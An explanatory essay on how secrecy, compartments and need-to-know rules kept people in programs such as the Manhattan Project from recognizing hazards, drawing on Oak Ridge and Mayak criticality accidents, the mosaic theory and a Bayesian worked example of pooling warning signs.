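# Compartmentalization and need-to-know as barriers to spotting hazards inside secret programs

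## How secret programs divide knowledge

Compartmentalization divides a program's information into parts and limits each person to the parts their work requires. Armies, intelligence services and weapons laboratories use it so that no one employee can give much away. The Byzantine Empire seems to have guarded the recipe for Greek fire, its incendiary weapon, in roughly this way. Much of the modern American practice dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

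The same division can keep people inside a program from noticing that something is dangerous. A hazard is a condition that can cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Some hazards are obvious to anyone nearby, but others are clear only to a person who has the right training or knows facts from several parts of the program, and secrecy rules may keep that person out. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence also limit what their own staff can see, so the problem is no longer limited to governments.

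### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a given level. Need-to-know is the rule that a person sees information only if their assigned task requires it, whatever their clearance. A compartment is a part of the secret information with its own list of people who may see it. Security officers "read in" a person by formally adding them to that list.

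The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out US rules for classified information, makes access depend on a finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. Someone in the executive branch, rather than the applicant, must determine that the applicant requires specific information for a lawful and authorized government function. In practice, a person who already knows roughly what a file contains must judge whether it is relevant to another person's work.

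Suppose a CIA analyst in the 1970s holds a Top Secret clearance, the highest level there is. She studies foreign radar signals and asks for a file that the Navy keeps in one of its own compartments. If her assignment has nothing to do with the file, she is refused for lack of need-to-know, despite her clearance. If her assignment requires the file, the Navy can still refuse her because she is not on the compartment's access list. *Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA*, an internal study (CIA, 1977), describes this second kind of refusal. The Navy gave the agency a fixed number of access slots, called billets, without carefully counting who needed them. By one estimate, the agency's work on electronic signals required ten times as many billets as it had in one compartment. Managers coped by briefing analysts into the compartment and then out again to free billets for others.

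Sensitive compartmented information, one of the two main families of formal compartments in the United States, covers intelligence sources, methods and analytical processes. The Director of National Intelligence establishes its control systems, and staff may read or discuss the material only in specially secured rooms. Its forerunners were the codeword compartments described in the 1977 study, which protected intercepted messages and satellite photographs. A general approval for one of these systems did not give access to all of it. Each subcompartment required its own approval, and an officer who needed access to every one would have needed about half a dozen approvals. The CIA had no central office that could confirm everything a given employee had access to, and its researchers had trouble finding anyone who was cleared for all the compartments or even knew they all existed.

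A special access program protects a specific class of information with stricter requirements than its classification level normally carries. Unless the President authorizes otherwise, the 2009 order lets only a few senior officials, including the secretaries of Defense and Energy, create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules cannot protect it, unless a statute requires the program. The order also calls for keeping the number of people with access reasonably small and for a yearly review by the head of the agency. The Information Security Oversight Office monitors the whole classification system, but for the most sensitive programs an agency head may limit the office's access to its director alone.

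### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization the heart of security. In his memoir, quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, he set out the rule that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job" and no more.

Secrecy was meant to keep Germany and the other Axis powers from learning of the bomb, speeding up their own work or sabotaging the American plants, and to preserve surprise. Groves claimed that compartmentalization also made people concentrate on their own tasks, on a project meant to deliver a weapon, not to satisfy scientific curiosity.

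The Manhattan Project's size partly explains why its compartmentalization was so strict. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took employment figures from the project's postwar records. The project had 125,310 active employees at its peak in mid-1944 and cost about $2 billion. Because of turnover, roughly half a million people had worked on it by August 1945, or about one American in 250. Construction crews turned over at an average of 17% a month at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and 20% a month at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Thousands of people therefore left every month, taking with them whatever they had learned.

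The National Counterintelligence Center describes how the Army applied the rule. Regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job, and barred the teams from inspecting or discussing one another's work. Officials broke up plant blueprints so that no reader could infer the whole. They had manufacturers make an item in one place and assemble it in another, and split orders for raw materials among suppliers. Most workers, including those who handled uranium at Oak Ridge, did not know exactly what their plant produced.

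Need-to-know restrictions applied even to high-ranking officials. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman had known nothing of the project before becoming President.

Laboratories exchanged information through channels that officials had specified in advance. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They agreed that the two sites would share only data that benefited the work at both. Their agreement listed the permitted subjects, named the people who could talk and fixed the procedure. For anything outside such an agreement, project leaders had to ask Groves or the district engineer for special permission. This kind of arrangement works well for information whose use somebody has foreseen, but much less well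 for surprises, and many hazards begin as surprises. Groves did allow one shortcut, to protect the schedule. Anyone who thought that something would delay completion by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly.

Scientists disputed the claim about efficiency. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that the bomb's uranium could have been ready eighteen months earlier if compartmentalization had not kept people from putting together the facts that pointed to the method. Szilard strongly opposed the policy, and his figure is a guess about what would have happened without it. But milder critics had similar worries at the time. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should be free of the restrictions, and Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, doubted that the 1943 terms were liberal enough.

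For hazards, the important words in the rule are "to do his job". An operator can run a machine correctly without knowing that the material in it is poisonous. Groves's wording does not specify whether staying safe is part of the job, so whether the operator "needs" that fact depends on how the person applying the rule interprets it.

### The security case

The case for compartments starts from the limits of vetting. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, written after Edward Snowden took thousands of classified documents from the National Security Agency, the security specialist Schneier pointed out that organizations have to rely on trusted people without being sure which of them deserve the trust. Schneier's first remedy is to give people only the information relevant to their work, rather than treating trust as all or nothing.

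Dividing knowledge limits the damage from carelessness as well as treason, because workers who talk too much can reveal only what they know. The Federation of American Scientists (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, reported more than 1,500 leak investigations, based on a declassified volume of the Manhattan Project's official history. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most of the leaks that investigators uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance.

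Compartments also limit how much one spy can steal. The project's leaders assumed that some spies would get in because they were hiring thousands of people, and their investigators eventually found about a hundred instances of espionage. The leaders were also short of scientists and knowingly employed some whose backgrounds worried the security staff, including Oppenheimer, a risk that dividing the knowledge made more tolerable.

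Compartmentalization gave the least protection at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team there, learned a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb and passed it to the Soviet Union. Counterintelligence agents did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war. A physicist working on the weapon would have needed to know a good deal about it under any version of the need-to-know rule, though Groves's defenders could reply that scientists at Los Alamos talked more freely than those elsewhere.

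Need-to-know discourages browsing, the habit of reading secret files out of curiosity or ambition, by requiring a reason for each request. According to the CIA study, however, some employees collected access approvals as status symbols, and people given access to a compartment often assumed they were entitled to everything in it. But few of them would have dared to take codeword material home, even among those who took home other classified papers.

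The case is serious, and some critics of the policy accepted it. James Franck, a physicist who disliked the restrictions, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but added that the country had wasted talent and lost time as a result.

### What compartmentalization is not

Secrecy from the public is separate from compartmentalization, since a program can hide its existence from outsiders and still let its members talk to one another. Los Alamos came closer to this than other sites, with weekly scientific meetings that the Nuclear Museum describes as an exception "inside the fence". Secrecy from outsiders also has its own motives. Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the project's leaders feared Congress in a way that they did not fear Germany. German knowledge of the bomb probably could not stop the project, but Congress could cut off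 the money or force a public debate. Shutting out legislators removes oversight, while compartmentalization shuts out engineers elsewhere in the program who might have recognized a fault.

The classification levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret indicate that disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. Compartments divide information at the same level by subject or source. A compartment may contain material at any of these levels, so it is a mistake to describe sensitive compartmented information as "above Top Secret", as people sometimes do.

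Compartmentalization is hardest to tell apart from ordinary poor communication. Even in organizations without secrets, departments fail to share information because they are busy, specialized, far apart or on bad terms. The CIA study distinguished "bureaucratic" compartmentation, which develops by accident, from formal codeword systems and the general need-to-know rule. If the person who lacked the information could have gotten it by asking a colleague, the compartment was probably not the obstacle.

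People do not request information they do not know exists, so a need-to-know test can miss people who could use it. In the CIA's survey of 163 employees, 73% said that nobody had denied them codeword information. The same study describes analysts who could truthfully have given that answer even though they lacked satellite photographs they could have used. They had never asked for the photographs because they did not know they were available. Basic information about lasers also lay unused in the intelligence agencies, and nobody was aware of it until a deliberate search turned it up. Compartments, overloaded files and narrow specialization could each have kept it from being noticed.

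### Five steps from a sign to a lesson

Splitting the path from a hazard to a response into steps makes it easier to find where a compartment did damage, if any. The five steps below are an original framework for comparing cases, not an established model.

1. Someone observes a sign, such as an odd reading or a sick colleague. A compartment can break this step by keeping people away from the place or the records where the sign appears.
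2. Someone who understands the sign sees it. A compartment can break this step by leaving the observer without the background that gives the sign its meaning, while the expert who has the background never sees the sign.
3. Someone combines signs that different people hold. A compartment can break this step by forbidding the holders to compare what they have.
4. The warning reaches a person able to act. A compartment can break this step when that person is not read in, so that nobody may tell them what the danger is.
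5. Others learn from what went wrong. A compartment can break this step by locking the account of an accident inside the program where it happened.

Not every hazard needs all five. A competent engineer who sees a single alarming reading does not have to combine it with other information, and a worker who can shut a valve does not have to warn anyone first.

The second step is easy to overlook because the information seems to have arrived. The CIA study gives the example of the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Most analysts did not know the ship was off the North Korean coast, so one who noticed unusual North Korean naval activity had little reason to raise an alarm.

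Security officials have long accepted the principle behind the third step when they protect secrets. The 2009 order allows them to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not. Signs of danger can likewise reveal more together than they do separately.

The order also contains a remedy for the fourth step. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head or a delegate may disclose classified information to people who are otherwise not eligible to receive it. But the clause is of no use if the compartments have kept everyone from recognizing the threat.

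## Workers who are not told what is dangerous: uranium at Oak Ridge

For part of the war, chemists at Oak Ridge worked with enriched uranium every day without knowing that enough of it in one vessel could kill the people around it. The physicists who understood the danger worked at Los Alamos and had not seen the plant.

### What a criticality accident is

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. The Oak Ridge plants existed to separate out a rare form, uranium-235, whose nuclei split easily when a neutron hits them. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In a small amount of uranium-235, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. In a larger amount, a smaller share escapes. The material becomes critical when each split causes, on average, one more split. A little beyond that point, the reaction grows very fast and gives off an intense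 burst of radiation. Pouring too much of the material into one tank is enough to cause this.

Water greatly reduces the amount of uranium-235 needed for a chain reaction. Neutrons slow down when they collide with the hydrogen in water, and slow neutrons are far better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235. The amount also depends on the container's shape, because a long thin pipe lets more neutrons escape than a drum of the same volume. Surroundings matter too, since a wall, a block of metal or a human body can send escaping neutrons back.

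The physicist Richard Feynman gave rough figures in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his wartime work. The Army had estimated about 20 kilograms for a bomb. He said that in water the dangerous amount was less than a tenth of that, then corrected himself to a hundredth. The accident record supports his first figure. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes a drum at Oak Ridge that went critical in 1958 with 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235 in about 56 litres of solution. The true minimum is lower, since the drum was not the most dangerous arrangement possible. But a hundredth would be 200 grams, which is too little, because the same report implies a minimum of roughly 600 grams for plutonium, and plutonium in solution needs less than uranium-235 does.

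Feynman also said that the plant would have blown up, which is too strong. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 22 criticality accidents in processing plants in four countries between 1953 and 1999. Nine people died and three survivors lost limbs, but the accidents damaged no equipment. Heat and bubbles in the liquid usually stop the reaction, though it can start again later. The danger is to people standing close to the vessel.

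### The inspection of the plant

Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, separated uranium with 1,152 electromagnetic machines. William Wilcox, a chemist there, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* that the product spattered over the inside of the machines. Workers washed it off with acid, and chemists purified the solution before the uranium went through a second set of machines. The plant therefore repeatedly dissolved its enriched uranium in liquid, where it takes less uranium to create a danger than in any other form.

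On Wilcox's first day, an executive told him that he would be working with uranium and must not say the word again until after the war. If he did, he would lose his job and might go to jail. The chemists did take precautions with the uranium. For example, they kept glassware inside steel containers, which did nothing to protect them from the uranium but let them recover the very expensive material if the glass broke.

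According to Feynman, Oak Ridge had trouble measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, but the results kept coming out wrong. Emilio Segrè, who led a group at Los Alamos, wanted to go and watch. The Army objected that Los Alamos information had to stay in one place, but he eventually went. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. They were astonished when he asked whether it would explode. The Army took their alarm as proof that it should have kept the information from them.

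The Army had considered the risk. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form, so it judged the plant safe. But it did not know about slow neutrons, so it did not see that its reasoning, though sound for dry metal, was wrong for a tank of solution. This reasoning may have done more harm than none at all, because people who think they have settled a question are unlikely to ask a physicist about it.

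Oak Ridge had physicists on site to ask. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, describe the night in November 1943 when a team that included Louis Slotin loaded uranium into a reactor there until it went critical. This happened sooner than planned because the estimate of the critical mass had been too high.

After Segrè's discovery, Oppenheimer told him by telegram to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was going to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stored in one room but had missed others on the far side of the same wall, which neutrons could pass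 through.

The remedies were simple. Staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes farther apart. But a colonel wanted Feynman to tell the plant's people what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Oppenheimer had told Feynman that if the right technical people did not come to the meeting, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety without them. They came, but Feynman used the same warning with the colonel, saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility unless the plant's people knew how it all worked. Refusing would then have left the colonel answerable for any accident. The colonel thought for five minutes and told Feynman to go ahead.

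The colonel had some reason to hesitate, because someone who learned that uranium-235 can multiply its own neutrons would be close to guessing what the plant was for.

Feynman then explained facts that were elementary at Los Alamos but new to his audience. Staff at Oak Ridge set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers designed a new plant in which no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman returned a few months later to check the blueprints, he could not read them. He pointed at a symbol, unsure whether it was a valve or a window, and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him that he was right. Although Feynman told this as a story about luck, the engineers had worked out the consequences of the stuck valve themselves, which they could hardly have done before his first visit.

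Feynman's audience at the meeting consisted of managers, officers and technical staff. He does not say that anyone explained neutrons to the workers who wheeled the containers.

### Two memoirs and a rival explanation

Feynman told this story some thirty years later to entertain an audience, and he is its hero. He was not there when Segrè saw the green solution. The printed talk also gives the digits of 1/243 as those of 1/273, an error that may be Feynman's or a transcriber's.

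In *A Mind Always in Motion* (1993), Segrè wrote that nobody had checked whether the chemical process might accumulate enough uranium to start a reaction. He blamed compartmentalization for the local chemists' failure to consider the danger. He found several places in the plant that were "outright dangerous". He too had orders not to reveal secrets, but he thought it better to stretch those orders than to risk a disaster.

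Feynman and Segrè disagree about why Segrè went to Oak Ridge and who fixed the plant. In Feynman's version, Segrè comes across the danger while looking into the measurements. Segrè remembered Oppenheimer sending him at once, with his colleague Richard Dodson, to look for this danger, and he credited the corrections to Dodson and himself. Perhaps he went twice, or perhaps the telegram reached him during the visit and he later remembered it as the start of the trip. Segrè's account of his own trip is probably more reliable, since he kept many notes and, according to his wife, spent months verifying details and dates. But he mentions Feynman's autobiography in his preface, so the points on which they agree may not be fully independent. Of the two, only Feynman describes the meeting with the colonel.

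Later accidents suggest that the green solution was more dangerous than the boxes. Of the 22 plant accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues describe, 21 involved solutions or slurries. None involved powder, and none happened in storage, though good storage rules may be part of the reason.

In a history included in Schlesser's training course notes, *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, the Los Alamos criticality specialist Hugh Paxton gave a different reason for the early ignorance. Designers had to plan the wartime plants without guidance on criticality because the necessary experiments could not start until enriched uranium and plutonium were available. This explains why nobody had exact limits, but not why the chemists had no idea that limits were needed. Los Alamos calculated usable figures once Segrè had raised the alarm. Compartmentalization better explains the chemists' ignorance.

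### Rules without reasons

Feynman told the colonel that people could not obey a set of rules unless they understood how the thing worked. This is literally false, since people often follow rules they do not understand. A more careful version of the argument is that nobody can write a rule for every arrangement of the material, and workers who do not know the reasons for the rules will not notice when an arrangement has become dangerous. An explanation would let them notice.

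Rule-writers do not foresee every hazard. Even Segrè, who knew the physics, missed the boxes behind the wall. A similar oversight led to a fatal accident in April 1957 at Mayak, a Soviet nuclear complex in the Urals. The rules limited each batch of highly enriched uranium to 800 grams, and McLaughlin and colleagues report that the operator kept to them. But uranium from successive batches had built up as a crust inside a receiving vessel, and nobody tracked the total. Two months earlier, the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning of the vessels with a simple acid rinse, partly to save time. Staff later found 3.06 kilograms of uranium-235 in the vessel. The operator died twelve days after the accident.

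The worker had no training in criticality. When the reaction threw some of the material out of a filter, he gathered it up by hand and put it back. But training might not have saved him, because he had no instrument to measure the build-up and could not easily look inside the vessel. The person who changed the cleaning procedure needed to understand criticality more than he did.

An accident at Mayak in March 1953 is better evidence on whether untrained workers recognize danger. Two operators who had been taught nothing about criticality moved plutonium solution into a vessel that already held five litres from an unrecorded transfer. The vessel went critical. One of them saw the liquid foaming and felt that the vessel was hot, but neither realized what had happened. They moved the solution back, diluted it, divided it between two other vessels and reported nothing. Then they continued their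 shift and took in another 614 grams of plutonium, although the limit was 500 grams per vessel. Two days later the man who had stood beside the vessel fell ill, and he eventually lost both legs.

The 1953 records also suggest that people may disregard a rule if they do not know its purpose. The procedures clearly required staff to leave certain vessels empty, so that fewer neutrons would pass between the full ones, but staff were filling them anyway. They may not have understood why the vessels had to stay empty, or the plant may have been short of room. It had already added a second row of vessels because the first could not hold all the solution.

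Feynman also described how soldiers at Los Alamos worked better once they knew the purpose of their work. The Army had sent young soldiers with engineering ability there to run IBM punched-card machines, which calculated how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took charge, Oppenheimer got special permission from the security staff, and Feynman gave the soldiers a lecture on what they were doing. They began to work at night without supervision and invent better methods, and they finished nine problems in three months.

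That would be a ninefold increase in speed, but other things had changed too. The previous leader, Stanley Frankel, had become absorbed in making a machine print mathematical tables the laboratory already had, and had stopped supervising. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours, which raised output without making any single problem faster. The soldiers may have worked harder because they now knew they were helping to win the war, which is an effect of morale more than of understanding. Even the size of the improvement is doubtful, since Feynman quotes Christy as saying the group was producing nearly two problems a month, not three.

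The way the soldiers corrected errors has some bearing on hazards. They noticed that a wrong number on one card spread only to neighbouring cards in each cycle, so they could recalculate a few cards around the mistake while the full deck kept running. People who saw the numbers as meaningless holes in cards would have been less likely to think of this.

### Experts who knew the danger

Experts who know the physics have still had many criticality accidents, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause. Of the 60 accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues review, 38 happened during experiments or in research reactors, where the operators are usually experts. Comparing these experts with plant workers is unfair to them, because experimenters approach the critical point on purpose, while plant workers try to stay far from it.

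In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking neutron-reflecting tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere when the assembly went critical. The radiation killed him. He had been the only experimenter in the room, and the laboratory responded by banning solo work on hazardous experiments (Malenfant, 1996, *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*).

The ban did not help Slotin. He had been at the start-up of the Oak Ridge reactor and, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, had assembled the core of the first atomic bomb tested. In May 1946 a colleague asked him to demonstrate how to bring plutonium close to criticality. Slotin said he could do it in about two minutes, and another physicist joked that he would leave if Slotin meant to go that fast. As Slotin held the top half of a beryllium shell over the plutonium,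 the shell slipped into place. There was a blue flash, and he threw the shell off, which stopped the reaction. He died of the radiation, and seven other people received excessive doses.

Malenfant suggests that Slotin and his colleagues had done such work safely so often that they stopped respecting the danger. He also blames managers for failing to learn from three earlier accidents. He argues that rules alone do not prevent accidents, and he ranks operators' experience and diligence first among the things that improve safety. Slotin's death fits that ranking poorly, since few people had more experience. It fits better with Malenfant's next recommendation, that every experiment should have at least two independent safety mechanisms. After Slotin's accident, the laboratory stopped assembling such experiments by hand until it could run them by remote control.

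Mayak had a similar accident in January 1958. After the death in 1957, the plant had set up an experiment to measure how much uranium solution its vessels could safely hold. The rules required the experimenters to drain the tank into small bottles afterward. To avoid this tedious job, three of them unbolted the tank and lifted it to pour out the rest. Their bodies reflected neutrons back into the solution, which changed shape as they moved it and went critical. All three died within six days. A fourth, standing 2.5 metres away, survived but later lost her sight. McLaughlin and colleagues call the team knowledgeable, but say one of the causes was that its members did not appreciate how much a change of shape could matter in a wide, shallow layer of solution.

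Paxton warned that inflexible rules can produce awkward procedures that tempt people to improvise, as the Mayak team did. Those who run safety programs have since tried to help workers understand the hazard as well as follow the rules. For example, a 2006 guide from the Idaho National Laboratory requires people who handle fissile material to understand the basics of criticality.

Engineers can also build vessels that stay safe whatever the user knows. In a narrow enough pipe, so many neutrons escape that the solution cannot go critical. By 1958 Y-12 was storing uranium solution in pipes five inches wide for this reason. On 16 June two operators filled the pipes with water to test for leaks, then drained the water into an ordinary 55-gallon drum. Uranium solution had leaked into one pipe from another wing of the building, where production had restarted, and it ran into the drum ahead of the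 water. An operator with six years' experience was watching for anything unusual, but he apparently missed the liquid's yellow colour. He noticed fumes, stepped away and saw a blue flash. Eight people received significant doses of radiation. An alarm sounded and they left at once, which saved at least one life.

Secrecy played no evident part in the 1958 accident. The night supervisor had found uranium solution where it should not have been, but nobody logged this, and accounts conflict on whether he told the man who relieved him. Both supervised the same wing, so compartmentalization did not separate them. No accident came from a single failure, according to the report's chapter on lessons, as relayed to a mailing list of internet engineers in NANOG's *DOE Review of Criticality Accidents* (2001).

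The effect of secrecy is harder to determine at Mayak. In their accounts of the 1953 and 1957 accidents, McLaughlin and colleagues report that operators lacked training, but they do not say that secrecy was the reason. Haste or indifference could also explain it. Two operators failed to recognize a criticality accident in 1953. Four years later, operators elsewhere in the complex still had no training in criticality, and their building had no alarm.

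By December 1965 Mayak had alarms and had taught its operators what to do when one sounded. It could teach them this without telling them anything about how a bomb works. That month an operator was given the laboratory result for the wrong batch over the telephone and unknowingly loaded a tank with seven times the permitted amount of uranium. The tank went critical eleven times. The operator left the area at the first alarm, and the rest of the staff went to an underground tunnel when more alarms sounded. Nobody received more than 0.3 rem, while the man beside the vessel in 1953 had received thousands of times as much.

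## Hazards visible only when separate pieces are combined

At Oak Ridge, Segrè needed to see only one container of green liquid to recognize the hazard. An aggregate hazard is harder to spot because its signs are alarming only in combination, so even an expert who sees one of them clearly has little reason to worry. Officials who guard secrets are familiar with this effect because they fear that enemies will piece together individually harmless facts.

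### The mosaic theory

American lawyers and intelligence officers call this idea the mosaic theory. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made the first detailed study of it in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He defines it as the idea that items of information of little or no use to the person holding them can become significant when combined with others. Agencies mostly use the theory to justify withholding records. When someone requests a federal record under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may refuse to release it, even if it is unremarkable on its own, because it could reveal something significant when combined with other information.

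In 1982 William Webster, the director of the FBI, described a test called Operation Mosaic. Judge Williams, who recalled it in a later case, said it concerned seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. Courts still accept that harmless-looking details can reveal something sensitive when combined. The Justice Department's *ACLU v. CIA* (2022) summarizes a ruling in which appeal judges compared minor details of intelligence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle and accepted the CIA's reasons for withholding information that a lower court had thought too old to be secret.

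Section 1.7(e) of the 2009 executive order makes the same theory a rule. It lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items only if the connection revealed by the collection meets the standard for classification. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013) adds that the clause covers only items that already existed.

A guide to classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists points out that classifying a compilation of unclassified pieces seems to protect nothing, because an adversary can collect the same pieces and compile them too. Another text on the Federation's site argues that officials facing this problem have usually failed earlier to find and classify the few items that give the secret away.

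The best-known attempt to stop someone from assembling a secret came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written about the design of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. He had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a clearance. With the Department of Energy's permission, he spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing their employees, and he pieced the design together from what he learned. The department sued, arguing that such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if Morland had worked it out himself. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper printed another amateur's account of the bomb and the government dropped the case.

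It is hard to say how much of Morland's success came from combining public facts. Someone may have leaked classified ideas to him, perhaps by accident. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. If so, most of the secret was available in a single source. But a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded.

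### From secrets to hazards

Morland assembled a secret from scattered pieces by touring plants and asking questions. Many workers in those plants knew secrets that he did not, but they could not tour the other plants as he did. Insiders whom the rules keep apart may therefore miss a hazard when each sees only part of the evidence. The usual example is the scattered warnings before the September 11 attacks, and the signs of an unsafe AI model could be spread across a company's teams in the same way.

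The comparison is imperfect because Morland knew that the hydrogen bomb existed and that a working design was possible. Insiders may have no idea that there is a hazard to look for, which makes their task harder. Their mistakes are also more serious, since an engineer who raises a false alarm may halt an urgent program, while a spy who combines the facts wrongly can try again. The value of combining signs therefore depends on how many false alarms it produces as well as how many hazards it catches.

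### A worked example

Suppose that 1 program in 100 has a certain hazard, and five compartments each watch for a different sign of it. Each sign appears with probability 0.8 if the hazard is present and 0.2 if it is not. The signs occur independently of one another among programs with the hazard, and also among programs without it. Managers will stop work and investigate if the chance of the hazard reaches 20%.

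Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of the hazard start at 1 to 99. A sign is four times as likely with the hazard as without it, so seeing one multiplies the odds by four. Looking for a sign and not finding it divides them by four. A compartment that sees its own sign reaches odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of 3.9%. That is far below the 20% needed to raise the alarm, so no compartment raises it, however careful its staff are.

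Now let one person see all five results. If *k* signs are present, the odds are 4^(2*k* − 5) to 99.

| Signs present | Chance that the hazard is real | Share of hazardous programs with this result | Share of safe programs with this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 5.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 39% | 41.0% | 0.6% |
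| 5 | 91% | 32.8% | 0.03% |

The alarm now sounds when four or five signs are present. It catches 74% of hazards and sounds in 0.7% of safe programs. Out of 10,000 programs, 100 have the hazard. The alarm catches about 74 of them and mistakenly stops about 67 safe programs, so slightly more than half of all alarms are correct.

The separated compartments perform worst when all five signs are present. The chance of a hazard is then 91%, yet each of the five managers can honestly report that their own evidence falls short of the threshold. A director who reads only those conclusions will find all five reassuring, and needs to see the signs themselves to judge the hazard better.

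Partial pooling can help. Two compartments that compare notes can raise the estimated probability of a hazard to at most 14%, which is still too low. Three can raise it to 39% if all their signs are present. An alarm that sounds only when all three signs are present would catch 51% of real hazards and sound in 0.8% of safe programs.

Managers could avoid sharing information between compartments by having each one raise an alarm whenever it sees its own sign. This would miss almost no hazards. But in a safe program, the chance that at least one of the five signs appears is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Of 10,000 programs, the rule would stop more than 6,600 safe ones to find the 100 dangerous ones. Only about 1.5% of alarms would be real, and managers would probably soon learn to ignore them.

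The 20% threshold makes sense if missing a hazard is four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harm from each is then equal at 20%. For an accident that could kill many people, four times seems far too low. If a missed hazard is more than about 25 times as bad, a compartment that sees a sign and cannot share it should raise the alarm alone, even though the probability of a hazard is only 3.9%. Pooling still helps at this lower threshold. A person who sees all five results would act on three or more signs, catching 94% of real hazards and stopping 5.8% of safe programs, compared with 67% if each compartment acted on its own sign.

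### Signs that share a source

These results depend heavily on the signs from different compartments being independent. If all five compartments unknowingly rely on the same instrument, their signs will appear together or not at all. Five signs then provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a hazard when they appear is 3.9%. An analyst who thinks the signs are independent will calculate 91% and stop the work. She will raise a false alarm in 20% of safe programs, and only about 4% of her alarms will be real. An analyst who knows about the common instrument will never raise the alarm, so in this case pooling catches no additional hazards. It would not help if the five compartments drew on two independent sources, since two signs raise the chance of a hazard to only 14%.

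Compartments make this error easier to make. Rules that protect intelligence sources often hide their identities from the analysts who use their information, so two analysts may not discover that they are relying on the same informant. Bringing the analysts together can therefore prevent a false alarm as well as reveal a real hazard, if they are allowed to discuss where their information came from.

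People can also count evidence twice when they combine opinions. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not, so each leans toward guilt by two facts to one. A vote that treats their opinions as independent produces a guilty verdict, although the group has three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones. In a safety review, the shared facts might be a good safety record and a passed inspection, while each person knows of one fault that the others do not.

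### What counts as a piece

Pozen considered the mosaic theory essentially valid but objected that agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways. If any fact might become revealing when combined with others, an agency can withhold anything. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a radio segment in which Pozen was interviewed, presents the theory as inherently and especially prone to abuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the uncontroversial claim that small facts can become significant together from its usual role as an argument in disputes over information.

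Accident investigators can misuse the idea too. After a disaster, they can nearly always find scattered facts that seem to point toward it, and then blame whatever kept those facts apart. The worked example suggests that a fact is a sign of a hazard only if it is more common when the hazard is present than when it is absent. A fact equally common in both cases leaves the odds at 1 to 99, however sinister it looks afterward. Investigators can test a fact by checking how often it turned up in similar programs that had no accident.

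This test makes a claim about a particular hazard falsifiable, but it is hard to use in advance because nobody has good data on how often the signs of an accident appear when that accident has never happened. People in a new program can still ask whether a fact would surprise them if everything were fine, although their answers will be rough.

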